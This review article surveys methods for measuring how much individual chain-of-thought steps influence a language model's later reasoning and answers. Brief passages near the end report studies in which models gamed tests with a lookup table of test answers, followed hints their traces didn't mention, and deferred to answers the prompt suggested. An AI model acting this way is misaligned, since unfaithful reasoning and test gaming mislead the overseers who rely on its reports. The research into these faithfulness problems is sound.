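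Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested how well language models judge a step's importance from the text. They compared models given no training for the task with models fine-tuned for it, which they call critics. They defined a step's importance as the change in the probability of reaching the trace's original answer when the step is added, and estimated that probability from 50 rollouts at each point. In traces from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, only 1.8 per cent of steps changed the probability by more than their threshold of 10 percentage points.

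Du and colleagues scored the trained critics and the untrained judges by the area under the precision–recall curve, where guessing gives about 0.02. Noise in the rollouts limits even a perfect predictor to roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The critics reached 0.28 to 0.30 on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces with a correct one. The best untrained judge reached one-ninth of the ceiling. Training therefore helps a reader of text considerably, so Gemini's result probably understates how much can be predicted from the text. But Nikankin and colleagues use only correct traces, where Du and colleagues found that even trained critics miss most of the signal.

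A score of 0.10 looks much worse than an accuracy of 80 per cent, but most of the difference could come from how rare important steps are. Suppose a probe classifies 80 per cent of both kinds of step correctly and only 2 per cent of steps are important. Of the steps it flags, the share that are important is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.02}{0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.98} \approx 0.08$$

Contrasting activations with text also has a more basic problem. During replay, the hidden states depend only on the text and the model's parameters, so a sufficiently good reader of the text could recover any information about the trace that the hidden states contain. The hidden states put that information in a form that a small classifier can use.

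### Activations from other models

Nikankin and colleagues ran each model's traces through each of the other models and trained new probes on those activations to predict the original labels. The new probes were as accurate as probes trained on the activations of the model that generated the trace, and the two probes gave most steps the same label. If the original probes relied on information private to the generating model, the new ones should have been less accurate.

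The researchers take this as a sign that importance is a fairly universal concept. It also suggests that the probe doesn't depend on information available only inside the model that wrote the trace, because a different model processing the same trace provides the same information. Unlike the text comparisons, the second model uses its training and the full context.

Probes work less well on models other than the one they were trained on. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues trained a linear map between two models' second-to-last layers. The mapped states had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the real ones. But probes that scored 76.6 to 82.5 per cent on their own model scored 65.3 to 69.9 on another DeepSeek model and 50.1 to 66.5 across model families. The models may represent importance differently, or the map may lose details that the probe needs, as the researchers acknowledge.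 The high cosine similarity doesn't rule out such a loss, because two high-dimensional vectors can differ in a few directions and still point almost the same way.

### Steps from the same trace

The paper describes an 80/20 split of the labelled steps into training and evaluation data and doesn't mention keeping the steps of a trace together. If the steps were split at random, most traces would have steps in both sets. The probe could then learn to recognise a trace and predict whichever label is more common in it.

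This could have a large effect because traces differ greatly in how many steps are removable. The removable share of the prefix has a standard deviation of 21 to 27 percentage points across traces. At one extreme, when no threshold below 1.0 passes the tests, the first stage removes nothing and every labelled step in the trace is important. Let p be the removable share of a trace's labelled steps. A probe that recognises the trace but can't tell its steps apart is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average accuracy would be

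$$\int_0^1 \max(p,\, 1-p)\, dp = 0.75$$

The actual distribution of p is unknown, so this shows only that the problem could be serious. The problem would also help explain why the probe needs context, since hidden states computed with the question and earlier steps identify a trace much better than those computed from a sentence like "Let's analyze" alone.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) measured this effect and found it small. The study trained probes to predict how a model responds to an altered reasoning step, and kept all examples from the same question in one group. Ignoring the groups changed accuracy by at most 2 points. But there were fewer than three labelled examples per correct trace, compared with about 37 in an average GPT-OSS-20B prefix on HARP, so the study's probes had less opportunity to learn about individual questions.

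Researchers could settle the question without new labels by keeping all steps from a trace in either the training set or the test set, or by training on HARP and testing on MATH-500. Balancing the two labels within each trace would also prevent a probe from improving its accuracy by identifying which trace a step came from.

### Labels made with gradients

The labels come from a selection process that uses the same model's gradients, so the probe may have learned which steps the gradient method scores highly. This is most likely for the removable label, because the first stage drops many steps at once based on their gradient scores.

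To check for this, Nikankin and colleagues trained probes on labels from the random-order version, which doesn't use gradients.

| Dataset and labels | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 14B | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, gradient | 80.0% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 81.6% |
| HARP, random order | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.4% | 79.6% | 80.9% |
| MATH-500, gradient | 83.8% | 80.5% | 83.5% | 80.5% | 82.8% |
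| MATH-500, random order | 80.1% | 78.1% | 77.8% | 74.9% | 77.1% |

The probes do about equally well on HARP and 2 to 6 points worse on MATH-500. When the researchers labelled steps at random, accuracy fell to 50 per cent. The probes' success therefore doesn't depend on gradient-based labels, which answers the narrow form of the objection well.

Both sets of labels still come from the same sufficiency and attainability tests, the same filters and the same rule that the last step must stay. A probe could learn that a step makes the next one more probable, which raises attainability, or that the step contains a result that lets the model answer immediately. Nikankin and colleagues say the probe captures whether a step is removable under these tests. The control supports that description, but it doesn't show that the tests measure importance in a broader sense.

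If a trace reaches the same result in two ways, the order in which the control removes steps can determine which version survives. A probe cannot predict a random order, so high accuracy means either that the order seldom matters or that some of the accuracy comes from recognising traces. Running the random procedure twice and counting how often a step gets the same label would show how predictable the labels are.

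The random-order version has no first stage, so it has no obvious middle group to leave out. The paper doesn't say which steps counted as removable in this control. If every removed step counted, the high accuracy would suggest that leaving out the middle group matters less than one might expect.

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* takes its labels from resampling, which uses neither gradients nor the removal procedure. Its probes also identify important sentences, with what the abstract calls reliable accuracy. The paper suggests this makes the importance measure less likely to be an artifact, but a probe can also learn an artifact that depends systematically on the text.

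### What the probe picks up

Probes trained on single layers perform similarly, whether they use the step's first, middle or last token or an average over all of them. None matches the full probe, although the one trained on the averaged activations of the second-to-last layer comes within 6 points of it for every model and dataset. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that importance is distributed across layers and positions. Since each layer adds to the vector it receives, the same information may also persist from one layer to the next.

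The researchers checked whether simple features of the text could explain the probe's predictions. They measured each step's relative position, length, count of numbers and operators, similarity to earlier steps and to the problem, and use of stock phrases such as "let me think". Each feature correlated only weakly with the probe's output, and a linear regression on all of them did better than guessing but much worse than the probe. This rules out simple explanations based on length or position. The predictions could still depend on nonlinear combinations of the features, or on recognition of the trace, which the features mostly don't capture because most of them describe individual steps.

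Probes trained on the activations of a randomly initialised model also did better than guessing, though worse than probes on trained models. An untrained network can't understand mathematics, but its hidden states still vary with the words and their context. Part of the probe's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on anything the model learned in training.

The researchers tried to interpret the linear probe by applying the logit lens to its weights at each layer. The logit lens converts a vector into the words it would make more likely. The resulting words had no recognisable connection to importance.

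### Decodable information and used information

A probe shows that a classifier can extract information from hidden states, but the model may never use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on data where a linguistic feature mattered with models trained on control data, and probes recovered the feature about equally well from both. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) includes the question of which causal claims a probe can support among the method's shortcomings. Belinkov also co-authored the study of step importance.

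A probe could predict a step's importance from the hidden states even if the model doesn't represent importance itself. In the pen problem, the hidden states at the end of s4 help predict what comes next, perhaps a multiplication by 2. If steps that lead directly into a calculation tend to be retained, a probe can predict whether s4 is retained from information about the upcoming calculation alone.

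Probes can also decode other properties of a trace early. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) predicts whether the reasoning will succeed from hidden states at the first step, with an AUROC of 0.787, though its subtitle calls the signal diagnostic rather than causal. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when a model's answer has settled. Ending traces at that point shortened them by up to 55 per cent with little loss of accuracy. The signal is therefore useful to whoever runs the model, but this doesn't show that the model relies on it.

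### An intervention that would show use

To show that a model uses a signal, researchers need to change the signal and observe a change in behaviour. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* did this for the length of a reasoning trace. It used linear probes to predict the length from hidden states at the question, then found a direction in those states whose magnitude affects how long the model reasons.

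*Amnesic Probing* (2020) takes the opposite approach by removing a property from the hidden states and measuring how the model's performance changes. For step importance, let u be a vector of length 1 that points from the average hidden state of removable steps to that of important steps, and let m be the midpoint between the averages. Replacing each hidden state h of a step with

$$h' = h - \big[(h - m)\cdot u\big]\,u$$

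removes the difference along that direction. The researcher would do this at every layer, because the signal is present throughout the model, and then let the model continue writing. If the model uses the signal, later steps should draw less on important steps whose signal is gone. Moving a removable step towards the important average should have the reverse effect.

The test needs controls, because any change to hidden states can disrupt a model. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that removing random directions hurt performance more than an older erasure method did in two of three cases. Random removal didn't hurt performance more than the two more precise methods, LEACE and mean projection, the second of which resembles the formula above. Performance also recovered better with these two methods when the researchers restored the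 missing information. An importance experiment would also have to compare its effect with that of a random change of the same size.

Nikankin and colleagues came close to such a test in an experiment they report as a negative result. They inserted a step into ten unrelated traces, averaged its hidden states, and put the average back in the original trace. This removes most of the information the hidden states had gained from their context, and the probe depends on that information. The model's answers rarely changed, whether the researchers averaged the step's hidden states, deleted the step, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler, so the answer is too insensitive to measure the effect of a single step. The researchers did find changes in the hidden states of later steps, usually larger after deletion or filler than after averaging or paraphrasing, but the pattern didn't separate steps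 into meaningful types. A test of use would have to measure whether those later steps still draw on the altered one.

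## Checking influence scores against the model's behaviour

Nobody knows the true dependencies between the steps of a real trace, so researchers can't check an influence matrix directly, entry by entry. Instead, they can resample a step and see whether the model writes different text afterwards, or delete the steps that a score ranks highest and see whether later steps become less probable. They can also use a task built with known dependencies, such as the lookup chains on which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane ran their flip-to-target test.

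Each of these standards has weaknesses. When a task has built-in dependencies between steps, the model may not follow them, because it can retrieve a fact from the prompt again instead of using the step it has just written. Such tasks also lack the false starts and checks that are common in real reasoning traces.

Resampling is noisy. Du and colleagues calculate that when the answer's probability is near 50 per cent, the worst case, comparing 50 rollouts before a step with 50 after it can reliably detect only changes of at least about 28 percentage points. Detecting a change of 10 points would take about 392 rollouts at each position. By the same formula, the 100 rollouts that Bogdan and colleagues use can detect changes of about 20 points or more. Du and colleagues address this by assuming that the probability stays level over stretches of the trace and jumps at a few steps, so that they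 can pool the rollouts within each stretch.

### Perturbation curves

A perturbation curve tests a ranking by deletion. For one later unit, the researcher ranks all the earlier units by influence score, deletes the top one, then the top two, and so on, replaying the remaining text each time. The curve shows how far the later unit's average log probability S has fallen after k deletions:

$$D_t(k) = S(y_t \mid \text{all earlier units}) - S(y_t \mid \text{top } k \text{ removed})$$

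If the ranking puts the influential units first, the curve rises early. The area under the perturbation curve (AUPC) summarizes this in one number, and higher is better. For CAGE, Walker and Ewetz report RISE, the area under a curve that tracks the output's probability as it falls, so lower is better.

In the pen problem, suppose deleting s4 lowers the log probability of s5 by 0.8, deleting s1 lowers it by 0.1, and deleting both lowers it by 1.2. A ranking that puts s4 first and s1 second gives a curve of 0, 0.8, 1.2, with an area of 1.4. The reverse order also ends at 1.2, but its area is 0.7.

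Wei and colleagues stop each curve after deleting 20 per cent of the earlier units and average the curves for all the later units in a trace. The test takes much more compute than calculating the scores, because every later unit needs its own series of deletions. To limit the compute, Wei and colleagues merge neighbouring steps until a trace has at most 100.

### AttriCoT

AttriCoT is the scoring method that Wei and colleagues propose. It treats each later unit's average log probability as a sum of contributions from the units before it:

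$$S(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbf{1}[x_s \text{ present}] + \sum_{\tau<t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbf{1}[y_\tau \text{ present}]$$

Here x stands for the units of the question and y for the units the model wrote, including the final answer. The coefficients α and β are the influence scores. The researchers find them by deleting units, replaying the text and fitting the equation by linear regression.

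The default version deletes each unit once, so the regression does no averaging and each coefficient is the fall in log probability when that unit is missing. If s5 has an average log probability of −0.4 with the full text and −1.2 without s4, the score of s4 is 0.8.

The linear model affects the scores only when some deletions remove more than one unit. Suppose a trace mentions the 36 pens twice, and the log probability of a later step falls by 2 when both mentions are deleted but doesn't change when only one is. Single deletions give both mentions a score of 0. A regression that includes the double deletion would give each a score of 1. An extended version of AttriCoT therefore also deletes random pairs of units, using as many pairs as there are units. In a trace with 100 units, it tries only 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so it would usually miss the two mentions of the pens. On GSM8K,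 the extra deletions increased the area by less than 1 per cent.

Wei and colleagues tested four reasoning models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on five datasets: GSM8K, MATH-500, exam questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The main competitor is based on the attention-suppression method of Bogdan and colleagues. In this version, however, it deletes the unit's text instead of blocking attention to it. Both methods therefore run the same single deletions but read different quantities from them. AttriCoT reads the log probability of the words in the trace, while the competitor reads the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the whole vocabulary. On GSM8K, the areas were:

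| Method | DeepSeek Llama 8B | DeepSeek Qwen 14B | DeepSeek Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Divergence after deletion | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Logarithm of divergence | 183.3 | 169.5 | 116.1 | 98.5 |
| Ranking by GPT-OSS-120B | 135.8 | 142.6 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Attention in one layer | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

The paper reports AttriCoT's improvement over the divergence method on GSM8K as up to 15 to 30 per cent. The table shows improvements of 3 to 19 per cent over the better version of that method and 19 to 69 per cent over the version with logarithms. On MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, AttriCoT beats the better version by 9 to 21 per cent. On ZebraLogic, it leads by at most 4 per cent for three models and is very slightly behind for Qwen3 8B.

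In the resulting matrices, influence falls steeply over the first few steps of distance and then levels off into a long tail. The question's influence is highest at the start of a trace, then drops and partly recovers in the middle or later part. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model goes back to the question to check its answer, but they haven't tested this.

They also found that a step's average influence on everything after it rises steeply towards the end of many traces. They consider this an artefact because a late step has few successors, all close by, so its average contains none of the weak long-distance links that lower the averages of earlier steps. Nikankin and colleagues use the same kind of average to decide which steps to try removing first. If their gradient scores also fall with distance, they will tend to try removing early steps before late ones, whatever the steps contain.

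### Does the test favour methods that delete text?

The deletion curve favours AttriCoT most clearly at its first point, which measures the fall in log probability when the top-ranked unit is deleted. The default AttriCoT score for each unit is the fall when that unit is deleted, so if units are ranked by signed score, no other ranking can do better at that point. With more deletions, another ranking could do better, because two units that matter little separately may matter a lot together. The results therefore show that single deletions predict the effect of joint deletions fairly well.

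The readout gives AttriCoT another advantage. If s2 makes the model less likely to write s4, deleting s2 lowers the perturbation curve. AttriCoT gives s2 a negative score and ranks it low. The competitor uses a divergence, which is never negative, so it may rank s2 high, which counts as a mistake in the test. A researcher who wants to know which steps changed the model's options in either direction might prefer the divergence.

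The comparison doesn't include a random ranking or one that puts the nearest units first. A nearest-first ranking might do well, since influence falls so quickly with distance. The comparison also omits gradient scores and attention suppression in its original form, so it doesn't show how they compare with deletion. A less circular test would check deletion-based scores against resampling, or check gradient scores by deleting text.

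### A cheaper version that uses attention

Wei and colleagues also try to avoid running the full model for every deletion. When they have access to the activations, they set the attention weights on a unit to zero in a single layer, rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, and recompute that layer's output. They then convert that output into token probabilities, skipping any later layers.

The areas were only 35 to 51 per cent of AttriCoT's, even though the researchers reported the best of five layers for each model. Fine-tuning the shortened network on ten problems improved the best result for only one of the four models. The researchers stopped developing this version after GSM8K.

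The shortcut leaves the keys and values of the steps in between unchanged, so it misses relayed influence. It also misses what the unit contributes through attention in other layers and, if the chosen layer isn't the last, all the processing above it. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the influence is relayed.

### Why measures can disagree

Besides covering different routes of influence, the measures compare different quantities:

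| Measure | Direct | Relayed | Sampling | What the score compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | In part | No | No | Where heads read from, not the effect |
| Attention removed in one layer | In part | No | No | Log probability of the written words |
| Gradient | Yes | Yes | No | Response to a tiny change |
| Attention suppression | Yes | Yes | No | Probabilities over the whole vocabulary |
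| Deletion with later text fixed | Yes | Yes | No | Log probability of the written words |
| Patching, then regenerating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Answers, or other newly written text |
| Resampling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Frequency of later sentences or answers |

This helps to interpret the correlations of about 0.2 that Bogdan and colleagues found between replay and resampling. Suppose that two measures have one component in common, which explains a share a of the variation in one and a share b in the other, and that everything else in them is unrelated. Their correlation is then

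$$r = \sqrt{a\,b}$$

If the common component explains half of the variation in one measure and 8 per cent in the other, the correlation is 0.2. Both measures could be perfectly accurate and still correlate this weakly, because each also measures things the other doesn't. Noise from a limited number of rollouts lowers the correlation further. If noise makes up half of the variation in the resampling scores, removing it would raise a correlation of 0.2 to 0.28.

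A correlation of 0.2 doesn't validate either measure, since the distance between steps could produce it on its own. If each measure correlated at 0.45 with how close two steps are, and the measures were otherwise unrelated, they would correlate with each other at 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.2. Researchers could rule this out by comparing only pairs of steps the same distance apart. They could also calculate the resampling scores separately from two halves of the rollouts, then use the correlation between the halves to estimate how much of the score is noise and therefore how highly any other measure could correlate with it. Du and colleagues use a similar split to set a ceiling for their predictors.

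Measures based on rollouts can also disagree with each other. Du and colleagues call their measure of a step's importance "advantage", and give the example of a logical expression that a strong model solves correctly from any point in its trace. A step that works out part of the expression is logically necessary, and replacing it with a step that isn't equivalent might have led to a wrong answer. Its advantage is still zero, because the model would almost always have written something equivalent. The "36 - 5 = 31" in s4 is probably such a step. It would be correct to find both that its advantage is close to zero and that deleting it with the later text fixed makes s5 much less probable, as it could.

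### Judged and measured importance

A reader who marks the important steps in a trace is also making a claim about influence. Du and colleagues describe two self-checks in a model's solution to a geometry problem. One checks whether the model set up the problem wrongly, and the other checks whether it gave point A the wrong coordinates. The first left the probability of reaching the final answer unchanged, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised that probability from about 52 to 94 per cent. The two sentences seem equally important when read on their own.

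Language models fine-tuned as judges picked the 0.5 per cent of steps they rated most important. In wrong traces, 55 to 60 per cent of the steps they picked changed the outcome, close to the maximum that noise in the labels allows. In correct traces, 8 to 16 per cent did, where the maximum was 72 per cent. The step that matters in a wrong trace is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to recognise, so the higher rate may not mean that the judges understand errors better.

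The GPT-OSS-120B ranking that Wei and colleagues tested also did badly, by a different standard, reaching 43 to 66 per cent of AttriCoT's area on GSM8K. The prompts for those figures included a worked example taken from AttriCoT's own scores, and adding this example raised the areas by 25 to 50 per cent. So judges do badly partly because their prompts don't specify which kind of importance the researcher means.

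A trace can also look like a careful argument when none of its steps affects the answer. Du and colleagues gave a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 100 real-life moral conflicts and measured whether any step changed the probability of its final answer by more than 10 points. Such a step appeared in 58 per cent of traces when the prompt gave no hint, but in only 15 per cent when the prompt suggested an answer. The model agreed with the suggested answer 95 per cent of the time. In traces without such a step, an influence matrix might still show strong links, because each step can depend on the one before it even if the answer was settled at the start.

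### Semantic and predictive dependence

Readers also judge which earlier steps a given step follows from. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare these semantic dependencies with what the model uses to predict its text. They have a language model identify each step's support, a smallest set of earlier steps from which it can be derived, given the problem. They then divide the step's total dependence on earlier text into two parts:

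$$I(A_i;\, A_{<i} \mid q) = I(A_i;\, \sigma_i \mid q) + I(A_i;\, A_{<i}\setminus\sigma_i \mid q, \sigma_i)$$

Here q is the problem, A is a step, σ is its support, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The last term is the extra information that the remaining steps give once the support is known.

In the pen problem, the support of s4 is s1 and s3. Suppose s4 has a log probability of −6 given only the question, −1.5 when s1 and s3 are added, and −1 when s2 is added as well. In this simplified version, the support raises the log probability by 4.5 and s2 raises it by another 0.5, so 10 per cent of the dependence lies outside the support.

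Liu and colleagues tested five instruction-following models, not trained specifically for long reasoning, on two mathematics datasets and a set of questions that require several facts. They also planted hidden influences by giving the model either its own earlier answer, with a note that an expert agreed, or an outline of its earlier solution. They told the model not to mention this help. The table shows the percentage of dependence outside the support for the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters.

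| Part of the response and prompt | MATH | Omni-MATH-2 | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response, normal prompt | 17.7 | 19.7 | 26.0 |
| Whole response, hidden answer | 17.2 | 19.6 | 24.2 |
| Whole response, hidden outline | 18.9 | 20.5 | 32.8 |
| Final answer, normal prompt | 3.1 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Final answer, hidden answer | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Final answer, hidden outline | 3.4 | 4.0 | 6.1 |

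With a normal prompt, the support accounts for about three quarters or more of the measured dependence, so readers' sense of which steps follow from which is a reasonable guide here. The method is biased towards this result, though, because any information that the support shares with other steps is counted as coming from the support. Errors in identifying the support lower its share, since an overlooked source counts as outside dependence. Liu and colleagues report that their conclusions hold when other models extract the support.

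A step may copy the notation or phrasing of earlier steps that it doesn't logically need, so dependence outside the support isn't necessarily hidden reasoning. The measure responded to the planted hints in roughly the right places. A hidden answer affected the final answer, and a hidden outline mainly affected the steps before it. But on the two mathematics datasets, the outline raised the measure for the whole response by only about one percentage point.

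The measure also responds to a hint indirectly, because the hint is in the prompt and the measure covers only dependence on earlier steps. If the hint stays in the prompt during scoring, it could make the answer easier to predict without the supporting steps. Those steps would then contribute less, and the outside share would rise even if the other steps contributed no more than before.

A strong dependence between steps may also be unrelated to the answer. In the same model, 31 to 55 per cent of the dependence on earlier text occurred in steps that the semantic graph didn't connect to the answer. When the researchers removed these steps and had the models answer again, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. The models evidently didn't need those steps to answer as accurately as before, but in the experiments on core subsequences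 they could often do without many of the other steps too.

### Ablation against position-matched controls

Another way to test a score is to use it to select steps, disable them, and compare the effect with that of disabling other steps at similar positions. This control is important because position alone affects many scores. Without it, a large effect might mean only that steps in that part of the trace matter.

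Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, use this design for one of six indicators of whether a model reasons like a model told to think step by step. They replay each response and compute the gradient of the answer's log probability with respect to every token's hidden state at every layer. They then take the absolute value of the dot product of each gradient and its hidden state. This resembles gradient times input, but uses hidden states instead of input embeddings. They add up the values within each step, put the layers on a common scale, and average across layers.

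The two steps with the highest scores are the nominees. The control is the other step closest to them in relative position, with length as a tie-breaker. The researchers set a step's hidden states at layer 18 to zero and let the model continue. In their main set-up, they disable each nominee separately and calculate

$$\Delta A = \text{correct}_{\text{control}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{correct}_{\text{nominee 1}} + \text{correct}_{\text{nominee 2}}\right)$$

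where each term is 1 if the model still gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. A positive value means that disabling the nominees did more harm.

They ran two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, yes-or-no questions and two sets of simple control questions, under three prompts. Of the 1,200 combinations of model, prompt and question, 488 had enough steps and a readable answer. The difference was zero in 86 per cent of those. It was positive in 33 cases and negative in 37, about what would be expected if the steps had been chosen at random.

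Singh and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary and make no claim about which steps matter. They note that the nominated step could be the one containing the answer, that the control might play a different role from the nominated step, and that gradients can miss influence where probabilities have saturated.

The intervention may also have been too weak to test the nominated steps. As the procedure is described, the original text stays in place through the last step, which will often already contain the answer, so the model only has to repeat it. Layer 18 may also be too high, since the patches in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup experiments had lost their effect by layer 20 in another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Disabling steps at a lower layer and regenerating the text from just after the disabled step would make any difference easier to detect.

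## What step-to-step scores leave out

An influence matrix could pass every check against the model's behaviour and still poorly describe how the model reached its answer. Two steps may duplicate each other, so neither seems to matter. The model may work out the answer from the question without using the trace, or reach it long before the trace ends. A high score doesn't show what the later step used from the earlier one.

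### Redundant steps

Suppose a trace for the pen problem states in two places, steps a and b, that there are 36 pens, and the model needs at least one of them to answer correctly. This is a logical OR. If a and b contained different facts and the model needed both, it would be an AND. With v as the probability of a correct answer, simplified to 0 or 1:

| Steps present | v if either is enough (OR) | v if the model needs both (AND) |
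|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only a | 1 | 0 |
| Only b | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the OR case, steps a and b each score 0 when deleted alone, as the two mentions of the pens did in the AttriCoT example. In the AND case, each step scores 1, so the scores add up to twice the total effect.

Removing pairs of steps would reveal a fact that appears twice, but not one that appears three times. A 62-step text has 37,820 triples, so testing larger groups soon takes too much compute.

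Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total effect among the steps. They average what a step adds over every order in which the n steps could be put back:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In the OR case, step a raises v from 0 to 1 if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5, and b's is the same. Both steps also get 0.5 in the AND case, so Shapley values can't distinguish duplicates from steps that only work together. The interaction v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅) distinguishes them, because it is −1 for the OR and 1 for the AND.

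If a fact appears ten times, each copy gets a Shapley value of 0.1, and a threshold might discard all ten. Adding up the values of steps with the same content would avoid this. Researchers usually estimate Shapley values from random orderings of the steps because the number of subsets is too large to evaluate them all. With 62 steps, 200 orderings would take about 12,400 evaluations.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use a much cheaper score with a similar purpose. They cut the trace off right after a step, make the model answer, and record the probability of the answer it gives after the full trace. They then change the numbers in the step slightly and measure how far this probability moves, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

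$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|\text{effect with context intact}\big| + \big|\text{effect with context altered}\big|\Big)$$

The True-Thinking Score (TTS) averages the effect of changing a step when earlier steps are intact and when they are altered. Suppose step b repeats the 36 from step a. With a intact, changing b may leave the probability of the answer at 0.90, an effect of 0. With a altered, changing b might lower the probability from 0.70 to 0.10, an effect of 0.60. The score is then 0.30, so the repeated step gets some credit.

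If the whole context counts as a single step, this is the Shapley formula for two steps, except that it ignores signs and alters numbers instead of removing text. Altering a number leaves two conflicting copies, and the model has to choose between them.

The duplicate can also be inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144. The model still answered 12, possibly because it had memorised the fact. The paper also describes the "Hydra effect", in which blocking one route through a network causes another to take over. An intervention can therefore change the mechanism it was meant to measure, and removing more of the text wouldn't reveal a backup stored in the model's parameters.

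### Answers that bypass the trace

If a backup route leads straight from the question to the answer, the model may not need the trace at all. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, test for this by comparing how sensitive the answer is to the prompt and to the trace. They compute the gradient of the answer's loss L with respect to each token's input embedding e and take its size, g. Each part of the text then gets a share of the total:

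$$g_t = \left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_t}\right\|_2, \qquad \text{prompt share} = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{prompt}} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}, \qquad \text{trace share} = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{trace}} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

A high prompt share is interpreted as a sign of a shortcut, and a high trace share as a sign that the answer depends on the written reasoning.

To check these measures, they added hints to graduate-level science questions and kept only the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether each reasoning trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4 per cent of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation in 54.3 per cent. The gradient shares ranked the two models in the same order, but a measure based on blocking the answer's access to the trace ranked them in reverse order.

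This is weak validation, because a measure had a 50% chance of ranking two models correctly by luck. The shares also depend on length. If a 100-token prompt averages a gradient of 0.02 per token and a 4,000-token trace averages 0.001, the trace gets two thirds of the combined total, even though the average prompt token has 20 times the gradient. A model that writes longer traces could therefore seem to rely on them more.

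Gradients include indirect influence, so the prompt share also counts information that reaches the answer through the trace's positions. Jia and colleagues call the measures diagnostics rather than definitive causal tests.

They have more direct evidence from arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75 per cent of the time. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on these problems with reinforcement learning, then changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the trace. As ordinary training went on, the answer came to depend more on the hint in the prompt than on the hint in the trace. The model also followed wrong hints more often, but its traces seldom mentioned them.

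Another experiment let only the trace's positions contribute directly to the parameter updates. This kept the balance near or on the side of the trace and made the traces mention hints more often. In a code-repair task, the same method led models to write their shortcut, a lookup table of the test answers, in the trace, but it didn't stop them from using the shortcut.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, look for bypass with activation patching. They run one prompt with reasoning text and one without, and copy hidden states from the second run over the reasoning positions of the first. They record how far the log probability of the answer falls, and compare this with the fall after patching the same number of random positions elsewhere. Apart from safeguards for very small values, their index at each layer is

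$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{reasoning}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

Falls of 0.6 and 0.2 would give an index of 0.5. On 20 yes-or-no questions, the index averaged 0.123 across layers for a small Phi model, which scored highest, 0.0014 for Qwen3-8B and exactly 0 for Qwen3-4B. The researchers interpret values near 0 as a possible sign that the model bypasses its reasoning. But they warn that later positions may already have taken in information from the reasoning at lower layers, in which case patching a higher layer has no effect.

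The experiment has more basic problems. The reasoning text came from the dataset rather than the model. For a separate set of ten questions about common misconceptions, the reasoning text was only the phrase "Let's think step by step", and the index was also close to 0. The mathematics results come from a single model, DialoGPT-large, which was built for conversation. Its index ranged from 0 on five of the 20 problems to 0.868 on another. Two models have identical rows in the main results, which suggests a copying error.

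The patch may also be faulty. The researchers describe copying states from the same token positions in the shorter prompt, but the shorter prompt may contain the answer at those positions. Inserting the answer's hidden states could make the answer more probable, and the index counts any increase in probability as zero.

Qwen3-4B scored 0 here, but Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane could usually redirect its answers to their lookup problems by patching a written step. A low index on one task therefore doesn't show that a model generally ignores its reasoning.

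### Answers settled before the text ends

A model may also need some of its trace but settle on an answer well before it stops writing. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B, both much larger than the models in most attribution research. It used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level science and multi-step reasoning.

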